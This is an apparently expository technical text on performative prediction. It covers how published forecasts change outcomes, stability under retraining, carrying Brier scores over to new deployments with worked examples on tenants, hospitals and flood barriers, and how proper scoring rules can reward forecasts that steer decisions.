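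The features x come from a fixed distribution, a prediction or decision ŷ follows, and the outcome is 1 with probability p\*(x, ŷ). The function p\* stays the same whichever model produced ŷ. It resembles a conditional forecast, with the prediction in place of the action. Kim and Perdomo show how to learn an approximation of p\* that is good enough to choose near-optimal decisions for many goals, from accurate forecasting to raising the graduation rate. The approximation also works under some changes in the mix of students, provided the predictions don't cause them. But the method needs data with randomly assigned decisions.

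Outcome performativity covers cases that forecast-invariance excludes. A stroke patient who skips exercises after a discouraging forecast violates forecast-invariance if the clinic records only the physiotherapy. Outcome performativity allows the forecast to affect the patient directly, as long as the clinic records which forecast the patient received. But the analyst has to know how people respond to every forecast that a new model might make. p\* also describes only one audience, and the theory doesn't imply that patients at another clinic, told the same number by a different doctor, respond in the same way.

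Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, had already used these assumptions to study how badly a forecast goes wrong when the deployed model changes. They assume that the outcome equals some function of the features plus α times the prediction. In their lending example, a lender sets interest rates with one model while gathering data, fits a risk estimate to the features and outcomes in those data, and then switches to another model to set rates. The risk estimate was right under the old rates, but the new rates have changed how many borrowers default.

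The loss added by the switch lies between (μ/2)α²d² and (γ/2)α²d², where α is the effect strength, d is the root-mean-square gap between the predictions of the two rate-setting models, and μ and γ are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss. For squared loss, both curvatures are 2, so the added loss is exactly α²d². With an effect strength of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, it is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The added loss is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models make the same predictions. A stable model meets the second condition because retraining does not change its predictions.

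The proof leaves out random variation in the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome scored with the Brier loss, the added divergence is 0.01, but the irreducible loss also changes. Suppose the old model predicted 0.5 for a group of borrowers who defaulted with probability 0.40. The risk estimate for them was also 0.40, so its expected loss was 0.24. If the new model predicts 0.7, they default with probability 0.50 and the loss rises to 0.26. If it predicts 0.3, they default with probability 0.30 and the loss falls to 0.22. The risk estimate is off by 0.10 in both cases, but its score improves in the second.

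### What the old records can reveal

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose a method, which they call predicting from predictions, that might have let the lender foresee the change. The lender records every prediction along with the features and the outcome, then trains a model to predict the outcome from the features and the prediction together. If the trained model recovers the true relation, the lender can feed it the predictions of a model it hasn't used yet and see what would happen.

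Most predictive models are deterministic, so two people with the same features always get the same prediction, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effects of the features. Suppose a borrower's debt ratio x runs from 0 to 1, the lender predicts ŷ = 0.5x, and the true probability of default is 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.4ŷ. The default rate in the records is then 0.1 + 0.4x. The formula 0.1 + 0.8ŷ, in which debt has no effect of its own, fits the records as well as the true formula does, and so does 0.1 + 0.4x, in which the prediction has no effect.

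The formulas give different answers when the lender changes its model. If the new model predicts 0.2 for everyone, a borrower with a debt ratio of 1 defaults with probability 0.38. The formula with debt alone gives 0.50, and the one with the prediction alone gives 0.26. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because every record satisfies ŷ = 0.5x. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any deterministic model, unless the analyst can assume more about the form of the relation. They then give three ways to avoid it.

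**Randomised predictions.** If the lender adds random noise to its predictions, borrowers with the same debt get different predictions, and the difference in their default rates shows how the prediction affects default. The old records can then be used to evaluate any new model whose predictions for each person had some chance of occurring under the old one. A company might already add such noise to protect privacy. But in lending, this would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which regulation currently rules out, according to the paper. When predictions affect outcomes only through a recorded decision, randomness in the decision is enough.

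The predictive model may be overparameterised, meaning more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the lender had predicted 0.5x² instead of 0.5x. The default rate in the records would be 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.2x². If an analyst knows that debt itself has a straight-line effect, the 0.2x² term must come from the predictions, and dividing 0.2 by 0.5 gives the correct coefficient of 0.4. The method also requires the two effects to be additive, with no interaction between them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find it plausible that modern models are complex enough. But the analyst can't confirm from the records that the direct effect is simple, and if it is curved, the method will attribute the curve to the predictions.

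When predictions are discrete, such as a lender's labels of "high risk" and "low risk", borrowers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical but get different labels. A jump in the default rate at the cutoff then measures the effect of the label. This method, called regression discontinuity, gives the effect only near the cutoff. To extend the estimate to everyone, the analyst again has to assume that the effects of features and predictions are additive.

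Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on census records of about 195,000 people in California, with simulated effects of predictions on income. They trained on data from one predictive model and tested on data from a very different one. When the predictive model was deterministic and linear, including its predictions as an input gave worse results than leaving them out, because the trained model attributed income entirely to the predictions. Including them worked as well as training directly on data from the new model once the researchers added even a little noise, gave the predictive model squared terms, or rounded its predictions to four values. When data were limited, errors still grew with the distance between the old and new models, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model in small steps.

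The method assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. The paper works through an exception in which data from a full deployment are helpful. Suppose a person's own prediction affects their outcome with strength 0.3, and the average prediction among their neighbours adds 0.1. An experiment that changes one person's prediction at a time measures 0.3. If neighbours are alike and get similar predictions, data from a full deployment show the combined effect of 0.4, which is the right number for predicting how a new model would affect the whole neighbourhood.

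### Retraining with the action on record

Boeken and colleagues assume that the distribution of outcomes given the action stays fixed, and so get a much stronger result on retraining. Their Theorem 6 assumes forecast-invariance and full support, meaning that every action has some chance of occurring after any forecast. One round of retraining with a strictly proper scoring rule then yields a correct conditional forecast, whatever the previous forecast was. The new forecast is also stable, and it is optimal in that its divergence is zero.

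Suppose the river office starts with a poor conditional forecast that gives the street a 0.6 chance of flooding with the barrier down and 0.4 with it up. The crew puts the barrier up when the barrier-down probability exceeds 0.5, but does the opposite on 5 percent of evenings. In the next winter's records, the street floods on 80 percent of evenings with the barrier down and 25 percent with it up, so the retrained forecast is 0.8 and 0.25. Publishing it leaves both rates the same, so retraining again does not change the forecast.

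Retraining a marginal forecast would instead make it swing between about 0.8 and about 0.25 from one winter to the next, because the crew's response to each forecast makes that forecast wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example to show why their theorem has to limit sensitivity. Theorem 6 has no such limit because the crew's reaction, however abrupt, changes only how often each action occurs.

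Full support lets the office correct both numbers. If the crew never departed from its rule, the mistaken 0.6 would go untested, and retraining could leave it in place for years.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to express the right answer. If the crew leaves the barrier down on only 5 of 100 evenings, the estimated flood rate for those evenings has a standard error of about 0.18. At that rate, it takes 2,000 evenings in total to bring the standard error down to 0.04.

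Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the lender, whose action is the interest rate, could deal with the effect of its rates by forecasting default separately for each one. The harder problem, in their view, is borrowers who change their finances to suit the model. Separate forecasts don't help if the features no longer mean what they did when the lender trained the model.

### Stability without smooth reactions

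The 2020 sensitivity condition rules out many ordinary uses of forecasts. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, a tiny change in the model can change which students get help, and so cause a large change in outcomes. Recent work has removed the condition by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models.

Perdomo (2025) did this for outcome performativity. His randomised forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and within each of a chosen collection of groups, however abruptly people react. They come from online algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. After running such an algorithm for many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the past prediction rules at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the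 square root of the number of cases. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, the forecasts are also performatively stable.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend the guarantee to the general framework, in which both features and outcomes can change. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. They prove that if a model is chosen at random from those such an algorithm produces over T rounds, no single model's expected loss on the resulting data is lower than that of the random choice by more than the algorithm's regret divided by T. That bound goes to zero as T grows. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded but assumes nothing about how people react.

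Randomising avoids the need to find a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-complete once reactions are strong enough, even if they are smooth. PPAD is a class of fixed-point problems that researchers widely believe to have no fast general solution.

For strongly convex losses, retraining is a no-regret algorithm if the forecaster trains on all past data instead of only the latest batch. In the flood case, the forecasts stop swinging between 0.8 and 0.25 if the office publishes the average flood rate of all past evenings. The crew stays at home when that average is at or below 0.5, so floods raise it until it passes 0.5 and the barrier lowers it again. The forecasts and the overall flood rate both settle close to 0.5. No fixed marginal forecast would have done better on those evenings, so the mixture of forecasts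 is stable, with an expected loss of 0.25.

Even without these assumptions, a stable forecast can still be bad. Perdomo gives an extreme example in which the outcome has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A mix of forecasts at 0.5 and very slightly above it is stable and calibrated on average, but its loss is close to 0.25, about the worst that any forecast can get in this example. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, has a loss of 0.01.

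Stability is also specific to one population. Suppose the river office uses its forecasts near 0.5 in another town, where the crew puts up the barrier whenever the forecast exceeds 0.3. The barrier goes up every evening, and the street floods on a quarter of them. The expected loss is still about 0.25, because a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whether or not the street floods. But a forecast of 0.25 would have had an expected loss of 0.1875 on the same evenings, so the forecasts are no longer stable even though their score has hardly changed.

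## If the relation is stable, how does a score carry over to a new deployment?

When forecast-invariance holds, an analyst can calculate what a forecast would score under a different action mix without waiting for new outcomes. The analyst needs the forecast's per-action losses, which are the expected losses among the cases that received each action. The overall average loss isn't enough.

Write f_a for the forecast given action a, and p_a for the actual probability of the outcome after that action. The per-action loss is

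ℓ_a = (p_a − f_a)² + p_a(1 − p_a).

The expected loss in the old deployment is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often each action occurred. For the new deployment, the analyst keeps the per-action losses and replaces the weights:

new expected loss = Σ_a π_new(a) × ℓ_a,

where π_new(a) is the share of cases that receive action a in the new deployment.

This transfer formula has three conditions. First, forecast-invariance must hold, so that p_a, and therefore the per-action loss ℓ_a, is the same whatever forecast people read. If the new deployment is in another town, the move must not change p_a either. Second, every action in the new deployment must also have occurred in the old one (overlap), because otherwise the records contain no loss for it. Third, the analyst must know the new action mix. The forecast doesn't have to be correct, because the per-action losses already include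 its errors.

The formula also works for a marginal forecast, which gives the same number whatever the action. The river office's forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.16 with the barrier down and 0.49 with it up. If the crew had put up the barrier on even a few evenings during the private winter, the office could have foreseen that publishing would triple its loss.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a city's advisers visit some of the tenants who might fall behind with the rent. The tenants are otherwise alike. Half of those who aren't visited fall behind, compared with a tenth of those who are. Two forecasters each publish a conditional forecast, and each forecast is wrong by 0.2 for one of the two actions, visiting or not visiting.

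| | Actual rate | Forecaster 1 | Loss | Forecaster 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Visit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In this city, the advisers visit 20 percent of tenants. Forecaster 1's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.226, and Forecaster 2's is 0.250. In a second city, which has more advisers, they visit 80 percent of tenants. The same formula then gives 0.154 for Forecaster 1 and 0.130 for Forecaster 2. The ranking reverses even though both forecasters make the same forecasts as before and forecast-invariance holds perfectly. This happens because Forecaster 2's mistake concerns tenants without a visit, who are much less common in the second city. The ranking switches when the advisers visit half of the tenants.

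Both losses are also much lower in the second city. A correct forecast, 0.5 and 0.1, would have a loss of 0.218 in the first city and 0.122 in the second, because outcomes are easier to predict for tenants who have had a visit. The gap between Forecaster 1's 0.154 in the second city and Forecaster 2's 0.250 in the first is therefore mostly due to the difference between the cities.

A forecaster who always says 0.5 has the same score in every city, but such a forecast is useless.

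### How much the old records are worth

Reweighting the old cases gives the same result as the formula. Suppose the first city has records on 1,000 tenants, 200 visited and 800 not visited. To match the second city's visit rate, the analyst counts each visited tenant 0.8/0.2 = 4 times and each unvisited tenant 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times, then averages the squared errors.

The result now depends mostly on 200 people. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) takes from Leslie Kish. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 3,250, so the effective sample size is about 308. If the first city's advisers had visited only 20 of the 1,000 tenants, it would be about 31.

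This is a rule of thumb, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that the approximation behind it does not account for which quantity the analyst wants to estimate, and that the error can be substantial. In the tenants example, the rule somewhat understates the precision of the comparison between the forecasters. The gap of 0.024 in the second city, estimated from the old records, has a standard error of about 0.007, which is as precise as an estimate from the outcomes of 427 tenants in that city would be. Part of the noise cancels in the comparison because the two forecasters' errors on the same tenant tend to rise and fall together.

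### When the action goes to different people

The action mix can stay the same while the action goes to different people. At the hospital where nurses chose which patients to visit, half the patients got a visit, and that share did not change when the director brought in a lottery. The formula that uses only the action therefore predicts that the loss would stay at 0.20, but the loss under the lottery was 0.275.

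The remedy is to apply the formula within groups of similar cases. With x for the features of a case, it becomes

new expected loss = Σ_x P_new(x) Σ_a π_new(a | x) × ℓ(x, a).

All three conditions now apply within each group, and the analyst also needs the mix of features in the new deployment. At the hospital, x is the risk group. The published forecast was 0.4 for patients with a visit and 0.2 for those without. The resulting losses are 0.24 for high-risk patients with a visit and 0.52 for those without, and 0.18 for low-risk patients with a visit and 0.16 for those without. Under the lottery, each combination accounts for a quarter of the patients, so the average loss is 0.275, as expected.

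The mix of features in a population can affect a model's score even when there is no action to consider. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call a feature a prediction error modifier if a model's expected error varies with it. If a model makes larger errors for older patients, its average error will be higher in a hospital with more of them, even if the chance of the outcome at each age is the same in both hospitals. Their estimator weights each case from the original population by the odds that someone with those features comes from the new one, and gives a valid estimate of the model's error even if the model is wrong.

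They also point out that for squared error in general, having the same average outcome given the features in both places isn't enough, because the spread around that average also affects the error. This isn't a problem for yes-or-no outcomes, because the probability also determines the spread.

*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) accounts for the action by estimating the squared error a model would have if everyone in the population received a given treatment. It extends this to policies that treat only some people. Its example is a model of heart disease risk for people who take no statins, built from records in which some people did take them. The weighting can use more features than the model does, so a clinic could carry over the score of a simple risk calculator by using detailed research records that aren't needed to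 run the calculator.

Their conditions are close to those of the transfer formula. Treated and untreated people with the same recorded features must have the same prospects under each treatment, and every kind of person must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. The recorded treatment must also be clearly defined, which Boyer and colleagues think is often not the case in electronic health records. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) defines a corresponding Brier score for whether an event happens by a given time under a stated treatment strategy. Its estimator gives extra weight to patients who remained under observation so that they also represent those who dropped out.

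### What justifies the reweighting

Data alone can't settle which features to reweight by. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show why with a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment's effect at each age is the same in both cities, the effect in New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

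where x is the treatment, z is age and the asterisk marks New York. The transfer formula has the same structure, with a squared error in place of the outcome.

Now suppose nobody recorded age, but both cities recorded language skills, which depend on age and don't affect the treatment or the outcome. The distribution of skills differs between the cities. If skills differ because New York's residents are older, and skills depend on age in the same way in both places, the cities differ in who would benefit. If the cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn earlier, the Los Angeles result holds in New York unchanged, and reweighting it by skills would introduce an error. The records can look identical in both situations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion and not a statistical one, so analysts need to know why two places differ as well as by how much.

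They represent this knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node S pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places:

```
S ──► action A ──► outcome Y     the new place differs in who gets the action
action A ──► outcome Y ◄── S     the new place differs in what follows the action
```

The per-action losses carry over if S points only to the action and the action and outcome have no hidden common cause. They may not carry over if S points to the outcome, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that the arrows omitted from the diagram are really absent.

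Variables are S-admissible if they make the outcome independent of S, given the action. When a forecast goes from private to public, a domain pivot serves the same purpose. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) lists S-admissibility with a second condition, transport-positivity, which is the overlap condition for features. If the outcome is independent of S given the action alone, transport-positivity holds automatically.

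The simple weights also work only for features that the action can't change. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a drug that affects a disease partly by lowering a biological marker. If the analyst uses the marker as z, the right weights are the shares of people in New York who would have each marker level under that treatment, not the shares in the city as a whole. For the same reason, a city that wanted to group its tenants by debt would have to measure the debt before the adviser's visit.

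In more complicated diagrams, it can be hard to tell by eye whether any valid formula exists. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, gave a complete procedure for causal effects, meaning that it returns a formula whenever the diagram allows one and otherwise establishes that none exists. Someone who knows both places still has to supply the diagram.

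### Weighting, modelling or both

Website operators have a similar problem when they want to know how a new rule for choosing advertisements would have performed on last month's visitors. The log records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement that appeared, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one decision rule, or policy, from records made under another. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the two usual methods and a way to combine them. These methods estimate a policy's average reward, but the same algebra works with a forecast's squared error in place of the reward.

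The direct method fits a model of the result for each combination of features and action, then averages the model's estimates over the new policy. Inverse propensity scoring weights each old case by the new probability of its action divided by the old probability. The two methods give identical answers for the tenants, who have no recorded features, but they differ when there are too many kinds of case to count separately. The direct method is biased if the model is wrong, while weighting can be very noisy if the policies differ a lot. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) still describes the choice in these terms.

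Dudík and colleagues' doubly robust estimator starts with the model's estimate and uses the weighted cases to correct it. Suppose a model estimates Forecaster 2's loss after a visit as 0.15 when the true value is 0.09. The direct method then gives 0.178 for the second city. In the old records, the squared errors of visited tenants average 0.06 below the model's estimate. These tenants are a fifth of the records and have a weight of 4, so the correction is 0.2 × 4 × (−0.06) = −0.048, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 0.130. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and the answer is still right, so the estimator fails only if both are wrong.

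A model can be wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports a test on records of forest types in which the direct method gave an interval from 0.679 to 0.688. The interval was about one-sixth as wide as those from the other two methods, and it missed the true value. The paper attributes such failures to a poorly fitting model combined with limited overlap, where the model has to extrapolate to actions that seldom occurred.

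Websites have an advantage over most forecasters because their own software chooses the advertisements. They can usually estimate the old probabilities well, although Dudík and colleagues note that engineering constraints seldom allow a perfect estimate. A forecaster whose readers are doctors or council officers has to infer the probabilities from how they behave.

### Actions nobody has taken

Without overlap, the old records can only put limits on the new score. At the hospital, every high-risk patient had a visit and no low-risk patient did, so the records lack two of the four losses needed to score the lottery. For high-risk patients without a visit, the forecast was 0.2, and the loss must be between 0.04 (if none return) and 0.64 (if all do). For low-risk patients with a visit, the forecast was 0.4, and the loss must be between 0.16 and 0.36. The hospital can conclude only that the overall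 loss under the lottery would be between 0.15 and 0.35. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

Even a randomised trial can leave such gaps. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) considers hospitals that test alerting software and later want to use an updated version. A trial randomises which hospitals use which model, but the model determines which patients trigger an alert. If the update raises alerts for kinds of patients who never triggered one in the trial, the trial's data don't show what will happen to them.

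Doctors may also pay more attention to an alert from a model that seldom gives false alarms, so the same alert for the same patient can lead to different outcomes under different models. Chen and Oberst handle this by assuming that better performance never makes an alert less helpful. Results from a less accurate model then give a lower limit for a new model, and results from a more accurate one give an upper limit.

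In their simulation, the probabilities in their table imply that one updated model predicts the onset of disease correctly for 62.5 percent of patients and another for 47.5 percent. Yet 71 percent of patients survive under the less accurate model, compared with 48 percent under the more accurate one. A hospital that chose between them by predictive score would therefore have picked the wrong model, even if the scores had carried over perfectly. The more accurate model raises alerts for the sickest patients, whom doctors were already watching closely. It also raises alerts where no model in the trial did, so the limits on its effect are wider.

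### Finding the new action mix

The second city can use the transfer formula only if it knows how many tenants its advisers will visit, but that number may depend on a forecast that hasn't been published yet. Boeken and colleagues' 2024 paper on decision support systems addresses this problem.

Boeken and colleagues (2024) prove that no method can recover the relation between features and outcomes in a new deployment using only the features and outcomes from the old one. They construct pairs of causal models that produce the same old data but different average outcomes after the change. Measuring the action taken in response to the prediction, and any causes it shares with the outcome, in both deployments solves the problem if these variables form a domain pivot and overlap holds. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the causal model, a pivot is necessary as well as sufficient.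 The analyst learns the outcome rate for each combination of features and pivot from the old records, then averages these rates over the mix in the new deployment, so the new outcomes aren't needed.

To measure that mix before launch, they suggest showing the forecast to a doctor and recording the treatment this doctor would prescribe. A second doctor, who hasn't seen the forecast, chooses the treatment the patient receives. If a system is already in use, the doctor can record an intended treatment before seeing the forecast, to show what the action mix would be without the forecast.

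This gives the hospital an action mix for a system that has not yet affected any patient. Boeken and colleagues admit such measurements may be hard to get. Stated intentions may also be a poor guide, because a doctor who knows a choice has no consequences may follow the forecast either more or less readily than one who has to treat the patient.

A simulation illustrates the method. In it, the risk of a bad outcome rises with a single feature, and if the predicted risk exceeds one half, someone takes an action that completely prevents the outcome. The share of cases that end badly falls from about half without the system to about 1 in 33 with it, so the deployment effect, meaning the change in the average outcome, is about −0.47.

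The developers then retrain the model on the new records. In those records, people with high values of the feature do well because the action protected them, so the retrained model predicts a low risk for them. As a result, nobody acts, and the share of bad outcomes returns to about half. This retraining effect is about 0.47. If the developers estimated it beforehand, they would see that they should not launch the new model. They could not see this from the retrained model's score on the records it learned from.

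As the paper describes it, however, the simulation breaks the paper's own overlap condition. Nobody receives the action in the first round, so those records contain no evidence that it works, and the estimate of −0.47 requires outside knowledge of the action's effect. The retraining estimate is easier to justify because high-risk people go without the action in the first round and receive it in the second, so the data include outcomes under both conditions.

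### When each forecast brings its own action mix

So far, both forecasters have faced the same action mix in each city. If a city decides how many advisers to hire after reading a forecast, the two forecasters may face different mixes. The weights in the transfer formula are then π(a | do(f)), the action mix that results from publishing f. The 2025 paper by Boeken and colleagues includes this dependence in its definition of the expected score.

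Suppose a third city has the same two outcome rates. Its council pays for visits to 80 percent of tenants if the forecast for a tenant without a visit is at least 0.4, and to 20 percent otherwise. Forecaster 1 gives 0.5, so 80 percent of tenants are visited and the forecaster's loss is 0.154. Forecaster 2 gives 0.3, so only 20 percent are visited and the loss is 0.250.

A fourth city's council cares more about whether visits work. It pays for 80 percent if the forecast with a visit is below 0.2, and for 20 percent otherwise. In this city, Forecaster 1 has a loss of 0.226 and Forecaster 2 a loss of 0.130.

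The winner is ahead by 0.096 in both cities, but in neither is the winner's forecast more accurate. The divergence is 0.032 for both forecasters in the third city and 0.008 for both in the fourth. The whole gap comes from irreducible loss, because the winner's forecast led the council to fund more visits, and visits make the outcome easier to predict. (A forecaster who understood this could try to steer the council.)

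The choice of action mix therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Applying the same mix to both forecasters gives them the same irreducible loss, so their scores differ only because of their errors. To predict the scores the city would observe, the analyst instead gives each forecaster the mix that their own forecast would bring about.

### If the rate itself changes

Suppose forecast-invariance fails in the second city, and 30 percent of tenants fall behind after a visit instead of 10 percent. The formula predicted losses of 0.154 for Forecaster 1 and 0.130 for Forecaster 2, but the actual losses are 0.218 and 0.258. Forecaster 1 has the lower loss, as in the first city, so an analyst who had ignored the change in the action mix would have picked the right forecaster by luck.

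The size of the error follows from writing the expected Brier loss as

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² + p(1 − 2f).

This loss is linear in p, so if the outcome rate shifts by d, the loss changes by d(1 − 2f). A forecast of 0.5 keeps the same loss, and a forecast above 0.5 has a lower loss when the outcome rate rises. The slope is 0.8 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.4 for a forecast of 0.3, so when the outcome rate after a visit rises by 0.2, Forecaster 2's loss on those cases rises by 0.16 and Forecaster 1's by 0.08. Visits make up 80 percent of the cases, so the overall losses rise by 0.128 and 0.064. Confident forecasts gain the most when they are right, but their scores also change the most when the outcome rate shifts.

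The same algebra shows how far forecast-invariance can fail before the ranking changes. In the second city, Forecaster 2's advantage is 0.056 − 0.32p, where p is the rate after a visit, so it disappears at p = 0.175. The prediction that Forecaster 2 will do better therefore still holds if p rises from 0.10 to 0.17, but not if it rises to 0.18. This threshold is often easier to discuss than forecast-invariance in the abstract, since an experienced adviser may have a view on whether publishing the forecasts could make visits that much less effective.

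The change could also make the old score too optimistic. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from a sample of people when both the sample and the wider population react to the predictions. In its worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the population negates them. For example, a pilot group that hears a forecast of 0.1 might fall behind at that rate, which gives a loss of 0.09. If the rest of the city reacts in the opposite way and falls behind at a rate of 0.3, the loss there is 0.25.

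*Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a procedure for hospitals. A hospital wants to know whether a new survival model is more accurate than its current one, but its own patients' outcomes won't be available for years. The procedure takes survival rates from another group of patients and allows the odds of survival at the hospital to differ from that group's by up to a chosen factor, possibly higher for some kinds of patient and lower for others. It then finds the largest and smallest possible difference between the two models' Brier losses. If the whole range, including sampling error, is on one side of zero, the procedure favours one model, and otherwise the hospital should wait.

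Their main technical point is that both models make predictions for the same patients. In the tenants example, if the odds of falling behind can differ by a factor of up to 1.35 in either direction, both with and without a visit, Forecaster 2's advantage in the second city is between 0.008 and 0.038, so the ranking holds. An analyst who bounded each forecaster's loss separately and subtracted would get a range from −0.009 to 0.055 and could draw no conclusion. That range is wider because it allows a high rate for one forecaster and a low rate for the other, which can't happen when both are predicting for the same tenants. An analyst who bounds the difference directly finds that the ranking holds up to a factor of about 1.56.

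Choi and colleagues tested the procedure on breast cancer patients in Rotterdam and Germany, on earlier and later patients in Rotterdam, and on two successive trials of treatment for a childhood kidney cancer. For each application, they randomly divided the original data 100 times. When the odds could differ by a factor of up to 1.22, their method favoured the new model in 30, 11 and 8 of the 100 divisions respectively, while separate bounds did so in 1, 0 and 0. The later outcomes favoured the new model every time, so none of these verdicts conflicted with them, but the applications couldn't show how the method behaves when the old model is better. Their simulations covered that case, and the method almost never gave a wrong verdict, although its 95 percent intervals contained the true range as little as 81 percent of the time when many patients had dropped out.

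The factor is the weak point, because the hospital has to choose it before seeing any outcomes. Choi and colleagues recommend basing it on clinical knowledge or on how much survival has differed between comparable groups of patients. Their three applications offer some guidance about ordinary differences between hospitals and periods, but nobody in them had acted on the forecasts being compared. To judge how much publication can change an outcome rate, an analyst needs evidence from places where people read different forecasts and took the same action.

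## Can a forecaster earn a good score by steering decisions?

The forecasters in the third and fourth cities were equally wrong, but in each city the one whose numbers led the council to fund more visits had the lower loss. Those forecasters were lucky, but one who knows how a decision maker will react can choose numbers to bring about a particular action. This can lower the forecaster's ordinary Brier loss even when forecast-invariance holds perfectly.

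Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). We can set it in a job centre that can send its clients on a computing course or a driving course. The outcome is 1 if a client finds work. Whatever the forecast, half of the clients who take the computing course find work, and a quarter of those who take the driving course do. The centre asks a forecaster for the probability of finding work after each course, then sends everyone on the course with the higher forecast.

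| Forecast for computing | Forecast for driving | Course chosen | Clients who find work | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (true) | 0.25 (true) | computing | 50% | 0.2500 |
| 0.20 (false) | 0.25 (true) | driving | 25% | 0.1875 |

The false forecast gets the lower loss. Nobody takes the computing course, so no outcome can show that the 0.2 is wrong. The forecast for the driving course is exactly right, so checking the forecaster's record against the results reveals no error. Boeken and colleagues would call the false forecast observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. The improvement of 0.0625 comes entirely from lower irreducible loss, and 25 fewer of every 100 clients get a job.

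Steering improves the score here because the better course has the less predictable outcome. If the better course led to work with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, their irreducible losses would be 0.09 and 0.24, and the honest forecaster would also have the better score.

The conflict can be much more serious. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit whose patients die with probability 0.9 under ordinary care and 0.2 with extra care. Honest forecasts for both options lead the unit to give extra care, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that extra care raises the risk of death above 0.9, the unit withholds it, and the expected loss falls to 0.09 because outcomes are easier to predict when 90% of patients die.

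### Why ordinary scores reward steering

Othman and Sandholm studied a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. According to Hudson's summary of their result, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can then guarantee that a single forecaster will reveal which action is best. In Theorem 2, Boeken and colleagues allow for other decision rules and show that the forecaster may even gain by being wrong about the action taken.

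The theorem compares two actions, one with an outcome that is hard to predict (probability p₀) and one with an outcome that is easier to predict (probability p₁). For the Brier loss, its condition is that some wrong forecast f for the easier action satisfies

p₀(1−p₀) > (p₁−f)² + p₁(1−p₁).

The condition holds when a wrong forecast for the easy action has a lower expected loss than a correct forecast for the hard one. At the job centre, the irreducible losses differ by 0.0625, so any wrong forecast for the driving course that is off by less than 0.25 meets the condition. The proof then constructs a decision maker who usually takes the easy action after seeing one such forecast and usually takes the hard action otherwise, so the forecaster gets a better score by giving that wrong forecast than by being honest.

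A clumsy decision rule can have the same effect, even if the decision maker isn't perverse. Suppose the centre chooses the driving course only if the forecast for computing is at most 0.4 and the forecast for driving is at least 0.4. The true forecasts lead to the computing course and a loss of 0.25. Forecasts of 0.4 for both lead to the driving course and a loss of 0.21. Both of these forecasts are wrong, including the one for driving, which is checked against outcomes, but they earn a lower loss than the true forecasts.

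Adding some randomness to the decision doesn't solve the problem. If the centre tosses a coin for a third of its clients and applies its clumsy rule to the rest, either course can follow any forecast, but the false pair still has a lower expected loss (about 0.218) than honest forecasts (about 0.240). The theorem holds whether decision makers give every action some chance or never act at random.

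Under any strictly proper rule, including the Brier loss, some probabilities have a higher irreducible loss than others, so a forecaster who influences the action can steer towards probabilities with a lower loss. The remedies therefore change what the forecaster is rewarded for, and each also requires something from the decision maker.

### Choosing at random and weighting the score

The oldest remedy comes from research on decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders in a decision market forecast the outcome of each possible action, and the decision maker acts on the final forecasts. Each trader earns money for improving on the previous forecast. Hanson suggested running a separate market for each action and cancelling all trades on actions the decision maker doesn't take.

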